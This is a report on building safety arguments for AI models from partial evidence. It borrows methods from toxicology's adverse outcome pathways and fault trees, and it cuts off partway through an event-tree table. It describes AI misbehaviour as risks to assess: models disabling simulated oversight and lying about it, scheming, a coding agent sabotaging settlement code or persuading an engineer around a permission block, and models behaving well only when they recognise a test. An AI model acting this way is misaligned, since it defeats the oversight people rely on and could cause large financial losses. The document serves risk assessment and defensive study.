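# Combining partial evidence along pathways to harm to argue that an AI model is safe

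## The argument and its four links

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, able to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Before a company releases such a model or uses it internally, someone has to judge whether it could cause a catastrophe, and they cannot test this by letting the catastrophe happen. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for one such harm, an AI system's escape from human control, which becomes fully visible only when it may be too late to undo.

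Different people gather different parts of the evidence. One team measures what the model can do, and another watches how it behaves when it could gain by cheating. Security engineers list the systems it can reach, and auditors try to get bad output past the monitors. The argument is that the harm requires A, B, C and D, and the evidence makes each of them doubtful, so the harm is unlikely. This conclusion can be much stronger than any single piece of evidence behind it, which makes the argument attractive but is also why it needs careful checking.

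Huang and colleagues take this idea from psychology and criminology, where theories attribute harmful conduct to a combination of motivation, capability and weak control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that loss of control requires capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the chance to do so.

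### The four links

A pathway is a sequence of conditions and events that leads from a model to a defined harm. A link is a condition that must hold for the harm to occur through that pathway. Four links recur in most pathways.

**Capability** is what a model can do when it, or its user, tries as hard as possible, so a test made with less effort underestimates it. For loss of control, the relevant capabilities in Bengio and colleagues' list include long-range planning, deception, persuasion and the model's ability to make working copies of itself.

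**Propensity** is how likely a model is to attempt a harmful act that it can carry out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensities as how often and why AI systems use the capabilities that undermine control. The "why" matters because propensity shifts with circumstances. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory experiments in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. These experiments show that the behaviour can occur, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary work under ordinary instructions.

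**Opportunity** covers the access, tools, permissions and circumstances that the harmful act requires. A model that can start new cloud servers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, regardless of how capable each model is. Bengio and colleagues also include the importance of the surrounding system, so the same permission matters more in an electricity grid than in a photo archive.

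**Oversight failure** occurs when review, monitoring and safeguards do not stop the act in time, whether or not the model evades them on purpose. For example, a reviewer might approve a bad change because they are tired or because the model disguised it.

Published schemes draw these boundaries differently. Bengio and colleagues treat evading oversight as part of capability. Huang and colleagues treat it as a separate factor, but have no separate factor for access. Keeping access and oversight apart is useful because access can be assessed from a list of permissions and oversight by testing the reviewers. Regulators also look beyond capability. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine a model's propensities and its "affordances", which are close to what this report calls opportunity.

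### A coding agent in a payments company

An invented example illustrates the links. A payments company moves $40 billion a day between shops, banks and cardholders. It uses a coding agent, an AI model that writes and edits software with little supervision, to work on its settlement code, which determines which account receives which money. The agent proposes changes, and automated tests, a second AI model and a human engineer check each one before release. Every 24 hours, the company compares the money sent with the money owed. The harm is a software change that causes losses above $1 billion.

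The harm needs four things:

- The agent can make such a change.
- It would try.
- It has the access.
- The change passes review until the damage is done.

The strength of the oversight link depends partly on how often the company compares its books. If misdirected money is never recovered, a fault could lose $1 billion by misdirecting 2.5% of the hypothetical company's daily payments, and a fault of that size might go unnoticed until the daily comparison. If the company compared its books every hour, the fault would have to misdirect about 60% of an hour's payments to lose as much before the next comparison, and somebody would probably notice that sooner. The oversight link is therefore much weaker with daily comparisons, even though the agent, its permissions and the reviewers are the same.

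The experience of Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) is a reason to fix the use, the harm and the decision before arguing about any link. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they invented a robotics company, RobotCorp, whose chief executive wants an AI coding agent to write product software. Its robots share a workspace with people, and the company wants to keep losses from faulty AI-written code below $10 million. The researchers started with a loosely defined decision about general use of the model across the company, and could not build a convincing safety argument for it. They then narrowed the use to the product developers' coding agent, added controls, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence.

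### When a person supplies the intent

The payments company could also lose its billion if a dishonest engineer asked the agent to write the change. The same four headings apply, but most now describe a person and a model together.

| Link | The agent acts on its own | A dishonest engineer directs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent can design and write the change unaided | Engineer and agent can do it together, each filling the other's gaps |
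| Propensity | The agent attempts the change though nobody asked for it | The engineer wants the theft, and the agent goes along with the request |
| Opportunity | The agent's own permissions reach the settlement code | The engineer's permissions reach it, and the agent can use them |
| Oversight failure | The checks miss a change that the agent wrote | The checks miss a change planned by someone who knows how they work |

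The propensity row changes most. When the agent acts alone, a safe disposition can break the pathway. In the misuse case, the person supplies the intent, and the model's disposition can help only by leading it to refuse. The engineer may get past that refusal by describing the work as innocent. Evidence that an agent never sabotages code unprompted therefore has little bearing on the right-hand column.

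The two columns can also combine. Barrett and colleagues compared their RobotCorp argument with guidance on human insiders and were surprised by what they had left out, including an AI system that influences employees for the worse and one that gives another hostile party access to systems or data. An honest mistake by the agent would be a further pathway, outside both columns, with the same access and reviewers but no attempt to cause harm.

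### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The argument uses the chain rule of probability to get from four doubtful links to an unlikely harm. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another holds, such as the chance of rain tomorrow given a storm warning tonight. Under the chain rule, the probability that several things all hold is the probability of any one of them, times the probability of another given the first, times the probability of a third given those two, and so on.

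Let A stand for the agent's ability to make the change, B for an attempt within a year, C for sufficient access, and D for a change that passes review until the damage is done. Then

$$P(\text{harm by this route}) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B) \times P(D \mid A, B, C)$$

where the upright bar means "given". Propensity, as defined above, is already a conditional probability: it is the second factor.

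Suppose, with invented values, that the probability is 0.8 that the model has the ability, 0.01 that it makes an attempt given the ability, 0.5 that it has the access given both, and 0.25 that it gets past review given all three. The product is 0.001, or one chance in a thousand per year. It is this low mainly because of the 0.01, since the other three values are not small.

The conditions after the bar are easy to overlook. Suppose the company's records show that review misses only 5% of ordinary faults (again an invented figure). Using 0.05 as the last factor would reduce the answer to one in 5,000. But that factor should be the rate at which review misses a harmful change from an agent that can write a subtle one and is trying to, and ordinary faults are not deliberately hidden. Some facts also raise the probability of several links at once, which needs separate treatment. The factors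 may come in any order, provided each is conditional on those before it. The product covers only this route, so the route through the dishonest engineer needs a separate calculation.

Researchers have written similar chains for both kinds of actor. For a model acting on its own, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, multiply three probabilities: that the AI can scheme, that it will if it can, and that an unacceptable outcome follows if it does. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The third probability covers the ability to do damage, the access and the failure of controls. For misuse, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, quote a chain from Wisakanto and colleagues in which a dangerous capability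 exists, someone misuses it, and harm results.

Balesni and colleagues offer their chain as a way to organise reasoning, and warn that current methods of assigning numbers to it would very likely give badly calibrated results. They also think the science of alignment, the effort to give models the goals their developers intend, is too young for a core safety argument to rely on the "will it" term. This weakens the payments company's one-in-a-thousand figure, which depends mostly on that term.

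Some experimental evidence supports multiplying, but it doesn't validate the formula. Huang and colleagues scored 13 models on motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, using 29 evaluation tasks, and multiplied the three scores. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only when a model both completed the risky objective and got past the monitor. The combined score's correlation with failure was 0.84 across models, using average failure rates, and 0.57 at the level of individual scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capability, yet Gemini failed more often, which is decent evidence that capability alone is a poor guide to failure. But each scenario combined one element from each of the same three factors, which favored a score of this form. The scores also aren't conditional probabilities, so they can rank models but can't give the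 probability of any outcome.

### How probable a link is, and how well supported the estimate is

Readers of risk estimates often run together two quantities: the probability of a link, and the strength of the support for that probability. Two imaginary teams at the payments company might both put the chance of an attempt at 0.01 a year. One has long records of similar agents, in which about one agent in a hundred tried something of the kind each year. The other has no records. It sees nine chances in ten that the agent would never try, and one in ten that training left it with a hidden aim on which it would act in one year out of ten. A tenth of a tenth is also 0.01. (These figures too are invented.)

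Both teams put 0.01 into the chain, and a reader who sees only that number cannot tell which team wrote it. However, the teams should react very differently to new evidence. One confirmed attempt in a realistic test would barely change the estimate of the team with the records. For the second team, it would establish that the hidden aim exists and multiply the estimate by ten. The second team therefore has much more to gain from further testing before release.

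Touzet and colleagues describe a series of levels for reporting uncertainty, taken from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. The lowest level only names the hazard. The next levels give worst cases, upper bounds, and then a single best estimate. The level above these gives a curve showing the probability of each size of loss, but this curve combines natural variation with lack of knowledge. The top level gives a family of curves, whose spread shows how far the sources or experts disagree, and so how much confidence the central curve deserves.

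Weak evidence can lead people to judge a probability too low or too high. "We found no sign of an attempt" is easily misread as "an attempt is improbable", though the search may have been weak. Bengio and colleagues point out that finding no risks in red-teaming, where testers play the attacker, does not imply that the risks are low, because testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources. Conversely, thin support for a low estimate does not mean that the true probability is high, only that the estimate is uncertain.

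### Safety cases and risk models

People who make or check such arguments use two kinds of document. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide one into four parts:

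- The objectives say what "safe enough" means. In their sketch, the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million.
- The arguments give the reasons for thinking that the system meets the objectives.
- The evidence supports the arguments.
- The scope states the conditions under which all this holds, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards.

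The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reader assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Buhl and colleagues' sketch relies on an inability argument: the model is safe because it lacks a capability that the harm requires. In the formula, this means arguing that the capability factor is close to zero, without relying on the other factors being low.

Touzet and colleagues describe building a risk model as two connected tasks: laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm is.

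A safety case and a risk model can contain the same four links but organise them differently. A safety case is organised as an argument. For the payments company, it would start from the claim that the agent is safe enough for settlement work, split that into smaller claims about ability, behaviour, access and review, and attach evidence to each. A risk model follows the sequence of events in which the agent writes a change, the reviewers approve it, the company releases it, payments go to the wrong place, and the daily comparison comes too late. If the company could prove that the agent has no route to the settlement code, the safety case for this harm might need little else. A risk model would still have to cover any other route by which a billion dollars could leave the company.

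Touzet and colleagues think this difference makes safety cases a poor substitute for risk models. The writer of a safety case looks for the smallest set of evidence that will credibly support the claim, and often replaces an untestable claim with a related testable one. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that a persuasive case can hide failures that nobody examined. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that little empirical evidence shows that they work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. In practice the two methods can usually be combined, because a risk model's estimates can serve as evidence in a safety case. The payments company could include its one-in-a-thousand estimate in a safety case, provided it also said how little it knows about the 0.01.

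## How toxicologists judge a chemical from partial evidence along a pathway

Toxicologists face a similar problem, because they cannot give each new chemical to people and wait to see who falls ill. Animal tests are too slow to clear the backlog of untested chemicals. Traditional toxicity tests have covered only a small percentage of the many thousands of chemicals in the environment, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report *Adverse Outcome Pathway (AOP) Research Brief*. For the others, toxicologists increasingly run several cheap laboratory tests, each aimed at one step on the way to an illness, and judge the chemical from the combined results. They have measured how often some of these judgements are right, which nobody has been able to do for judgements about whether an AI will cause a catastrophe.

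### The parts of a pathway

An adverse outcome pathway is a step-by-step account of how a first molecular event leads to injury. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 countries that agrees on standard chemical tests, runs a programme for writing and reviewing these accounts. In the programme's instructions, Villeneuve, Meek and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Handbook 2.8*, build each pathway from four parts:

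- The molecular initiating event is the first interaction between the chemical and a molecule in the body.
- A key event is a measurable change in the body without which the injury cannot develop by this route.
- A key event relationship connects an earlier event to a later one and describes how far a change in the first predicts a change in the second.
- The adverse outcome is a harm that matters to regulators, such as a tumour.

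EPA compares the key events to a row of dominoes. If one stays standing, so do all those after it. But after a weak push, the first two can fall without toppling the third. In the terms of the payments example, a key event is a link, which means it is necessary for the harm but not enough to produce it.

A pathway describes a mechanism rather than a particular chemical, so any substance that sets off the first event may go on to cause the rest. Toxicologists therefore judge once whether the pathway is real, and then judge separately for each chemical whether it sets the pathway off. Arguments about an AI model can easily merge these two judgements. For example, "the agent failed our sabotage test" is evidence about the agent. No test of the agent supports the claim that "a theft on this scale requires sabotage of the settlement code", because that claim is about the payments company.

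### Grading the evidence for a pathway

Villeneuve and colleagues ask developers to grade the support for a pathway as high, moderate or low on three main counts.

Biological plausibility is whether established biology explains why one event would cause the next. Toxicologists give a high grade to the step from chemically altered DNA to mutations, because biologists understand it well, and a low grade to a statistical association with no known mechanism.

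Empirical support concerns whether measurements fit the proposed order of events. The earlier event should appear sooner than the later one, at the same or a lower dose, and in at least as large a share of the subjects. Suppose immune cells multiplied at doses where nobody could detect the reaction that supposedly sets them off. The reaction may not be the cause, or the method for detecting it may be too insensitive. Villeneuve and colleagues want developers to look for problems such as this insensitivity before grading the support.

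Essentiality is whether later events in a pathway depend on an earlier one. In a typical experiment, researchers give two groups of animals the same dose of a chemical and block one event in one of the groups, for example by disabling a gene that the event needs. If the later events disappear only in that group, the blocked event was necessary for them. If they continue unchanged, either the event was not essential or the body has a way around it. A partial drop suggests that only some of the harm goes through the event, or that the block was incomplete. Toxicologists grade the evidence for essentiality as high when it comes from direct experiments like these, moderate when it shows only that the later events rise and fall with the earlier one, and low when it is absent or contradictory.

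Developers grade plausibility and empirical support separately for each relationship, but give essentiality one grade for the whole pathway. Plausibility counts most and empirical support least. This order makes sense because two events can rise in the expected order when a third factor drives both, and more measurements of dose and timing won't necessarily reveal that factor's role, whereas blocking an event can.

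A pathway can still be credible when the evidence for one step is weak. For example, a poorly understood step between the second and third events matters less if good studies connect the first event directly to the fourth. How strong the evidence must be also depends on the pathway's use, since choosing which chemicals to test next requires less confidence than a full risk assessment. *Refinement of a workflow for human relevance assessment of adverse outcome pathways* (van den Brand and Meerman, 2025) treats a pathway as established once the overall evidence is at least moderate.

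### Skin allergy and the two-out-of-three rule

One of the best-studied pathways leads to skin sensitisation, the process by which contact with a chemical makes a person allergic to it. First, the chemical bonds covalently to proteins in the skin. Keratinocytes, the main cells of the outer skin, respond with inflammation and changes in gene activity. Dendritic cells, which alert the immune system to foreign material, then become active. Finally, T cells that recognise the altered protein multiply, and later contact with the chemical can cause a rash called allergic contact dermatitis.

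The usual animal test, the mouse local lymph node assay, measures a response near the end of this sequence. Researchers put the chemical on the ears of mice and measure how much immune cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. OECD's *Guideline on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2021), usually known as Guideline 497, offers an alternative that uses no new animals, with one laboratory test for each of the first three events. The last two columns of the table show each test's agreement with the mouse assay on about 168 chemicals, as reported in OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026).

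| Key event | Laboratory test | Positive result | Sensitisers identified | Non-sensitisers cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to skin proteins | Direct peptide reactivity assay (DPRA) | The chemical uses up more than 6.38% of two small protein fragments, on average | 70% | 85% |
| Keratinocyte response | KeratinoSens | A light-producing gene in the cells becomes over 1.5 times as active | 71% | 70% |
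| Dendritic cell activation | Human cell line activation test (h-CLAT) | One surface marker rises over 1.5-fold, or another over twofold | 81% | 67% |

A laboratory runs the tests for any two of the three events. If the results agree, that result is the verdict. If they disagree, the laboratory runs the third test and goes with the majority. Results close to a cut-off don't count as clear. A chemical that uses up 7% of the protein fragments is technically positive, but 7% is in the borderline range of 4.95% to 8.32%, so the laboratory can reach a verdict only if the other two tests are both clear and agree. Otherwise the chemical is "inconclusive".

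| Comparison | Sensitisers identified | Non-sensitisers cleared | Overall accuracy | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against mouse results | 89 of 108 (82%) | 22 of 26 (85%) | 83% | 34 |
| Rule against human results | 42 of 47 (89%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 89% | 10 |
| Mouse test against human results | 44 of 47 (94%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 82% | None |

The three dish-and-test-tube experiments matched the human results somewhat better than the mouse did, but only because they did better on the non-sensitisers, of which there were just eight or nine. The mouse did slightly better on the sensitisers. The rule's 82% detection rate for sensitisers also leaves out inconclusive results. Of the 135 sensitisers in the mouse data, the rule identified 89, missed 19 and was inconclusive on 27. A regulator who applied the rule to every chemical would therefore get a correct warning for about two-thirds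 of the sensitisers.

Some evidence also suggests that similar rules do worse on unfamiliar chemicals. Lhasa Limited's *Generation of novel in chemico in vitro skin sensitisation data* (2023) compared several combined approaches on a small set of newly tested chemicals. They distinguished sensitisers from non-sensitisers with 75% to 83% accuracy against mouse results, but only 37% to 67% against human results. The data were interim and Lhasa sells software for this kind of prediction, so these figures don't overturn the OECD's, but they are a reason to expect less than 89% accuracy on a chemical unlike those in the reference set.

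The 2021 version of the OECD guideline covered whether a chemical is a sensitiser and, by a separate method, how strong a sensitiser it is. In 2025 the OECD let laboratories substitute newer tests for the original ones and added a third part for estimating the dose at which sensitisation becomes a concern. The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) described that update as the first international acceptance of a non-animal method for predicting the degree of a chemical's toxic effects. *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) reported that the 2026 update added a second, regression-based way to estimate the dose.

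The substitute tests generally performed about as well as the originals, but the comparison in OECD's *Annex 9* (2026) shows how little human data there is. When one newer skin-cell test replaced KeratinoSens, the rule cleared three of the five chemicals that do not sensitise humans (60%), down from four (80%).

### When the tests make the same mistake

A majority of three tests can be more reliable than any one of them, provided that they don't go wrong together. Suppose each test gives the wrong answer for 20% of chemicals, and that the errors are independent, meaning that one test's error makes the others no more or less likely to err. The majority is wrong when exactly two tests err or when all three do:

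$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104$$

The majority errs 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single test.

Now suppose that one chemical in ten has a property that makes all three tests give the wrong answer, and that the errors are otherwise independent. If each test also errs on about 11% of the remaining chemicals, its overall error rate is still 20%. The majority now errs 13.1% of the time, and adding more tests with the same weakness will never bring that below 10%. If the three tests always erred on the same chemicals, the majority would err 20% of the time, and the second and third tests would add nothing. Overlapping errors can even make the majority less accurate than a single test. Suppose that only the first and second tests err on a tenth of chemicals, only the second and third on another tenth, and only the first and third on another tenth. Each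 test still errs 20% of the time, but the majority errs 30% of the time.

The skin tests do share mistakes. If their errors were independent, the majority would identify about 83% of the sensitisers in the mouse data, given the sensitivities in the first table. When the OECD applied the majority rule to all 168 chemicals, including the borderline ones, the rule identified 74% of the sensitisers. h-CLAT alone identified 81%, but it also raised many more false alarms. In the human data, the majority identified 83%, compared with about 90% expected under independence. The majority did as well on non-sensitisers as independence predicts, but this is weak evidence because the mouse data include only 33 of them.

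Some chemicals become sensitisers only after air or the body's enzymes have altered them. Most laboratory tests reproduce little or none of that chemistry, so they can miss the same chemicals. The reference set contained 29 suspected examples, all positive in mice. Among those with clear results, DPRA missed 7 of 26 and KeratinoSens missed 9 of 27. h-CLAT missed only 1 of 23, but the two-out-of-three rule still missed 4 of 23. Derek Nexus, software that checks a chemical's structure for warning signs, identified all 27 for which it gave a usable answer. This different kind of evidence helped, but the score slightly overstates how much, because developers had trained such software on animal results, including results from the mouse assay.

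Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the mouse test. The laboratory tests disagree with it more often about chemicals that dissolve well in fat. Many of these chemicals poisoned the cells in the laboratory tests, so they can't have failed to reach them through the watery medium. The OECD's analysis of human data suggests that the mouse test's false alarms cluster among the same chemicals. When several tests disagree with the reference in the same way, it's worth asking whether the reference is wrong.

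As an alternative to a majority vote, Guideline 497 includes a scoring method that adds up points from DPRA, h-CLAT and structural software, and counts any chemical with at least two of a possible seven points as a sensitiser. The version with Derek Nexus identified 93% of human sensitisers, but cleared only four of nine non-sensitisers. The choice between the methods depends on which mistake is worse. For an AI model that might cause a catastrophe, missing the danger is far worse than a false alarm, so two reassuring results should not override one alarming result.

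### Why nobody multiplies the test results

The two-out-of-three rule does not multiply probabilities, as the payments company did. The company's four probabilities were for different conditions that all had to hold before it lost the money. The three skin tests all bear on the same fact, whether the chemical is a sensitiser.

Multiplying the tests' probabilities would give absurd answers. Suppose each of three tests, taken alone, made it 80% likely that a chemical is a sensitiser. Their product is 51%, and a fourth such test would reduce it to 41%, so each new piece of evidence for the danger would make the chemical look safer. AI evaluators can make the same mistake. Three evaluations of whether the coding agent can write a well-hidden fault all belong in the capability factor, and treating them as three separate conditions for harm would make the final risk estimate far too low.

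### From a verdict to a dose

A quantitative pathway attaches numbers to the relationships between events, so that a toxicologist can use the size of the first event to estimate the probability or severity of the outcome. This helps a manufacturer work out how much of a chemical is too much, which a yes-or-no verdict can't do. Paini, Campia and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a qAOP framework for predictive toxicology*, worked on three such pathways, including one to liver cancer. In that pathway, overactivity of a liver enzyme causes chemical stress that damages liver cells. The liver replaces them by cell division, and prolonged, uncontrolled division promotes tumours. The team started with the later steps, which had good data and were close to the cancer.

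Toxicologists give each step in the pathway a response curve, and the output of one curve is the input to the next. In an invented example, a dose that kills 3% of a rat's liver cells might cause no extra cell division, while one that kills 10% might double the rate of division. The doubled rate might then raise the rat's lifetime chance of a liver tumour from 2% to 5%. If an early step has a threshold, a small dose can have no effect at the end of the pathway, which a list of events would not show.

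The alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading into it. Researchers also use such networks for AI risks. Multiplying probabilities is correct here, between the steps of the pathway. If protein binding led to a keratinocyte response with probability 0.9, that response led to dendritic cell activation with probability 0.8, and that activation led to T-cell growth with probability 0.5, the chance of getting from the first event to the last would be 0.36. This assumes that each event depends only on the one before it. A test result for one event also changes the probabilities of the events before and after it.

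Paini and colleagues preferred a Bayesian network for skin sensitisation because it can combine different kinds of data, attach a degree of confidence to each prediction, and estimate how much another measurement would add. It might also show that some tests are unnecessary. The data made this difficult, because few studies measured each event at a range of doses and the units didn't match. One test gives a percentage at a fixed concentration, while another gives the concentration that produces a threefold effect.

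SARA-ICE, the method that the OECD accepted in 2025, avoids part of this problem. It is a Bayesian model that estimates a human dose directly from whatever test results exist, without a curve for each step. According to Unilever's *SARA-ICE defined approach added to OECD skin sensitization guideline* (2025), it uses data from human, mouse and laboratory tests on more than 400 chemicals to estimate the dose that has a 1% chance of sensitising a person. Unilever helped to develop the method and, as a maker of soaps and creams, has a use for it.

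### What a negative result can rule out

If a pathway works like a row of dominoes, a chemical that fails to set off one event cannot cause the later ones, so a single negative result should be enough to clear it. This holds only if the event is essential to the pathway, the chemical has no other route to the same harm, and the test is sensitive enough to detect the event if it occurs.

Skin sensitisation falls short on the last two. The pathway covers chemicals that form covalent bonds with proteins, mainly at sulphur-containing sites. AOP-Wiki, the public collection of pathways, cautions that the pathway may not cover reactions at other sites. Nickel, one of the most common causes of contact allergy, attaches to proteins by a different kind of bond, and the guideline warns that some of its tests may not be applicable to metals. A negative DPRA result for a nickel compound would therefore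 be weak evidence that people won't become allergic to it.

Missing a sensitiser is the more common error. DPRA missed about 40 of the 135 mouse sensitisers and correctly cleared 28 of the 33 non-sensitisers. A chemical from this set that tested negative was thus more likely than not to be a sensitiser, partly because the set contains so many of them. Among 1,000 chemicals of which only 200 were sensitisers, the same error rates would give 740 negatives, of which 60, or about 8%, would be sensitisers. A negative result would then be much more reassuring, but still not enough to clear a chemical.

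The distinction between an event and a test for it also explains how a chemical with one negative test can be a sensitiser under the two-out-of-three rule, even though every key event is essential. The rule treats the negative result as a probable test error, not as proof that the event failed to happen. AI developers who argue from inability need the same distinction. A failed attempt at a task shows that the model did not do it under those conditions, but the safety argument requires that the model cannot do the task and that no route to the harm avoids it.

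Even when toxicologists are certain of their verdict, it covers only the hazard, meaning what the chemical could do to someone who came into sufficient contact with it. EPA stresses that an adverse outcome pathway is not a risk assessment, because it doesn't address exposure. A strong sensitiser sealed inside factory equipment may harm far fewer people than a weak one in a hand cream. If SARA-ICE put the 1% dose of an ingredient at 100 micrograms per square centimetre of skin, and the cream left one microgram there, the user would receive a hundredth of that dose. At ten times the concentration, the user would receive a tenth of it, but the hazard would be the same. For an AI model, the counterpart of exposure is the opportunity to cause harm. A capability test can't show whether the payments company has given the agent access to its settlement code.

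### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI evaluators can borrow the pathways and the grades without much trouble. It's harder to borrow the things that let toxicologists check their answers.

The OECD could score its rule only because it had reference chemicals with known outcomes, and these were hard to obtain. Its experts compiled 2,255 usable results from patch tests on people, dating back to the late 1950s. About 97% of those results did not settle a chemical's full classification on their own, mainly because testers had usually tried only one dose. The experts agreed on a classification based on the human data for 66 chemicals. AI evaluators have no collection of models known to have caused catastrophes or not, so they can't count how often a judgement of "safe" has proved wrong.

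AI developers can build a partial substitute for known outcomes. A developer could train some models to carry a hidden flaw, such as a habit of weakening payment checks when a certain supplier's name appears, and mix them with ordinary models before giving them all to evaluators who don't know which is which. The evaluators' score would measure how well they find flaws of that kind. It might not apply to flaws that arise by accident in training, and the weak results on Lhasa's unfamiliar chemicals are a reason for caution. Simulated cases, like the 400 that Huang and colleagues ran, also provide known outcomes, but only for simulated harm. Companies can keep real records of lesser harms, such as ordinary software faults.

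Of the advantages toxicologists have, AI evaluators can best imitate the ability to block an event. In a copy of the settlement system, the payments company could withdraw the agent's permission to edit code, instruct it to misdirect a payment, and see whether it still succeeded. The company could then restore the permission and remove the human reviewer. Evaluators can test propensity in a similar way. In the simulated-oversight experiments that Bengio and colleagues described, researchers can leave out the instruction to reach the goal "at all costs" and see whether the models still disable the oversight.

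However, unlike a chemical, an agent pursuing a goal might look for a way around the block. If it lacked permission to edit the code, it could persuade an engineer to paste in the change. A successful block is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in an animal, and the result may not hold for the next model, which could find a way around that the last one missed. The company would have to repeat the experiment with every major upgrade, using an agent that was really trying to get around the block.

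An AI model, unlike a chemical, can react to being tested. Chemicals can behave differently in a dish and on skin, as the ones that need air or enzymes do, but toxicologists found that difference by comparing dish results with results from mice and people, and it stays the same from one test to the next. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave well only while the evaluation lasts. That could invalidate every test of its propensity at once, just as one property of a chemical can make all three skin tests give the wrong result, and evaluators would have no data on catastrophes to help them notice the error. More realistic tests make recognition less likely, but they can't stop a model from reacting to a test it does recognise.

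## Drawing the pathways to harm

A toxicologist who tests a new chemical can often look up a pathway that other scientists have drawn and reviewed. Nobody has drawn the pathways for the payments company's coding agent, so whoever judges the agent must draw them first. Later evidence can't make up for a missing pathway. For example, the company could spend a year testing whether its agent would sabotage the settlement code and still learn nothing about the risk of an honest mistake.

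Touzet and colleagues say a well-formed scenario should name the initial hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order, the points where a safeguard could succeed or fail, and the final harm. The final harm is the best place to start because it determines which hazards and events matter.

### Defining the harm

"Severe harm" is too vague a term for drawing pathways to harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm, and found that the argument never defined the term. They set their own threshold, based on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale, of a single incident that causes over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

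The payments company's threshold is also $1 billion, but the company must still decide whether misdirected money counts as lost if the recipients return it, and whether a leak of $3 million a day counts once it passes $1 billion after a year. Suppose the company counts only money that it can't recover, but includes all the losses from one software change, however slowly they build up. The slow leak is then a pathway to the harm. It may also get past the daily comparison more easily than a sudden loss, since staff could dismiss a $3 million gap in $40 billion as a timing difference.

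### Working backwards with a fault tree

An analyst draws a fault tree by writing the harm at the top, asking what would directly cause it, and then asking the same about each cause. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. Each branch ends at a condition that someone can test or look up, such as the agent's permissions.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* (1981) became the leading guide to fault tree analysis. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that the agency had earlier stopped using numerical risk analysis after a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. NASA returned to such methods only after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

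A simple tree for the payments company might look like this:

```
A software change causes unrecovered losses above $1 billion
AND
├── A harmful change is ready for release
│   OR
│   ├── The agent sabotages the code
│   │   AND  (1) it can write a harmful change that looks innocent
│   │        (2) it tries to
│   │        (3) it has permission to edit the settlement code
│   ├── A dishonest engineer uses the agent
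│   │   AND  (4) an engineer with access wants to steal
│   │        (5) the agent helps, and together they can write the change
│   └── The agent makes an honest error
│       AND  (6) it misunderstands a task and misdirects money
│            (3) it has permission to edit the settlement code
├── The company releases the change
│   OR
│   ├── (7) the tests, the second AI model and the human all miss the fault
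│   └── (8) an engineer has let the agent release changes without review
└── (9) losses pass $1 billion before the company stops or recovers them
```

The honest error can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose a busy engineer asks the agent to tidy up duplicate customer records, gives it wide permissions and lets it release the result directly. The agent merges the records of different shops that share a name, and money starts going to the wrong shops. By the time the company notices, many of the recipients have spent it.

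Engineers call a set of conditions a "minimal cut set" if the conditions together suffice for the harm but would no longer suffice if any one were removed. This tree has three ways to produce a harmful change and two ways to release it, which gives six minimal cut sets.

| Source of the change | Review misses the fault | No review takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the agent | 1, 2, 3, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 |
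| Dishonest engineer | 4, 5, 7, 9 | 4, 5, 8, 9 |
| Honest error | 3, 6, 7, 9 | 3, 6, 8, 9 |

Condition 9 appears in all six sets, so a company that could reliably stop or recover losses early would block every pathway in the tree. Condition 2, the agent's attempt, appears in only two, so even perfect evidence that the agent never attempts sabotage would leave four pathways open. Touzet and colleagues suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which pathways to quantify first. But the number of conditions in a set is only a rough guide, because four common conditions can easily be more likely to occur together than two rare ones.

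### Working forwards with an event tree

An event tree starts from the model or one of its actions and branches wherever a safeguard could succeed or fail. For example, a tree could start with the agent submitting a faulty change that would misdirect 1% of payments, which is $400 million a day.

| Review | Daily comparison | Recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the change | Not needed | Not needed | No loss |
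| Misses it | Reveals it after one day | Succeeds | Clean-up costs |
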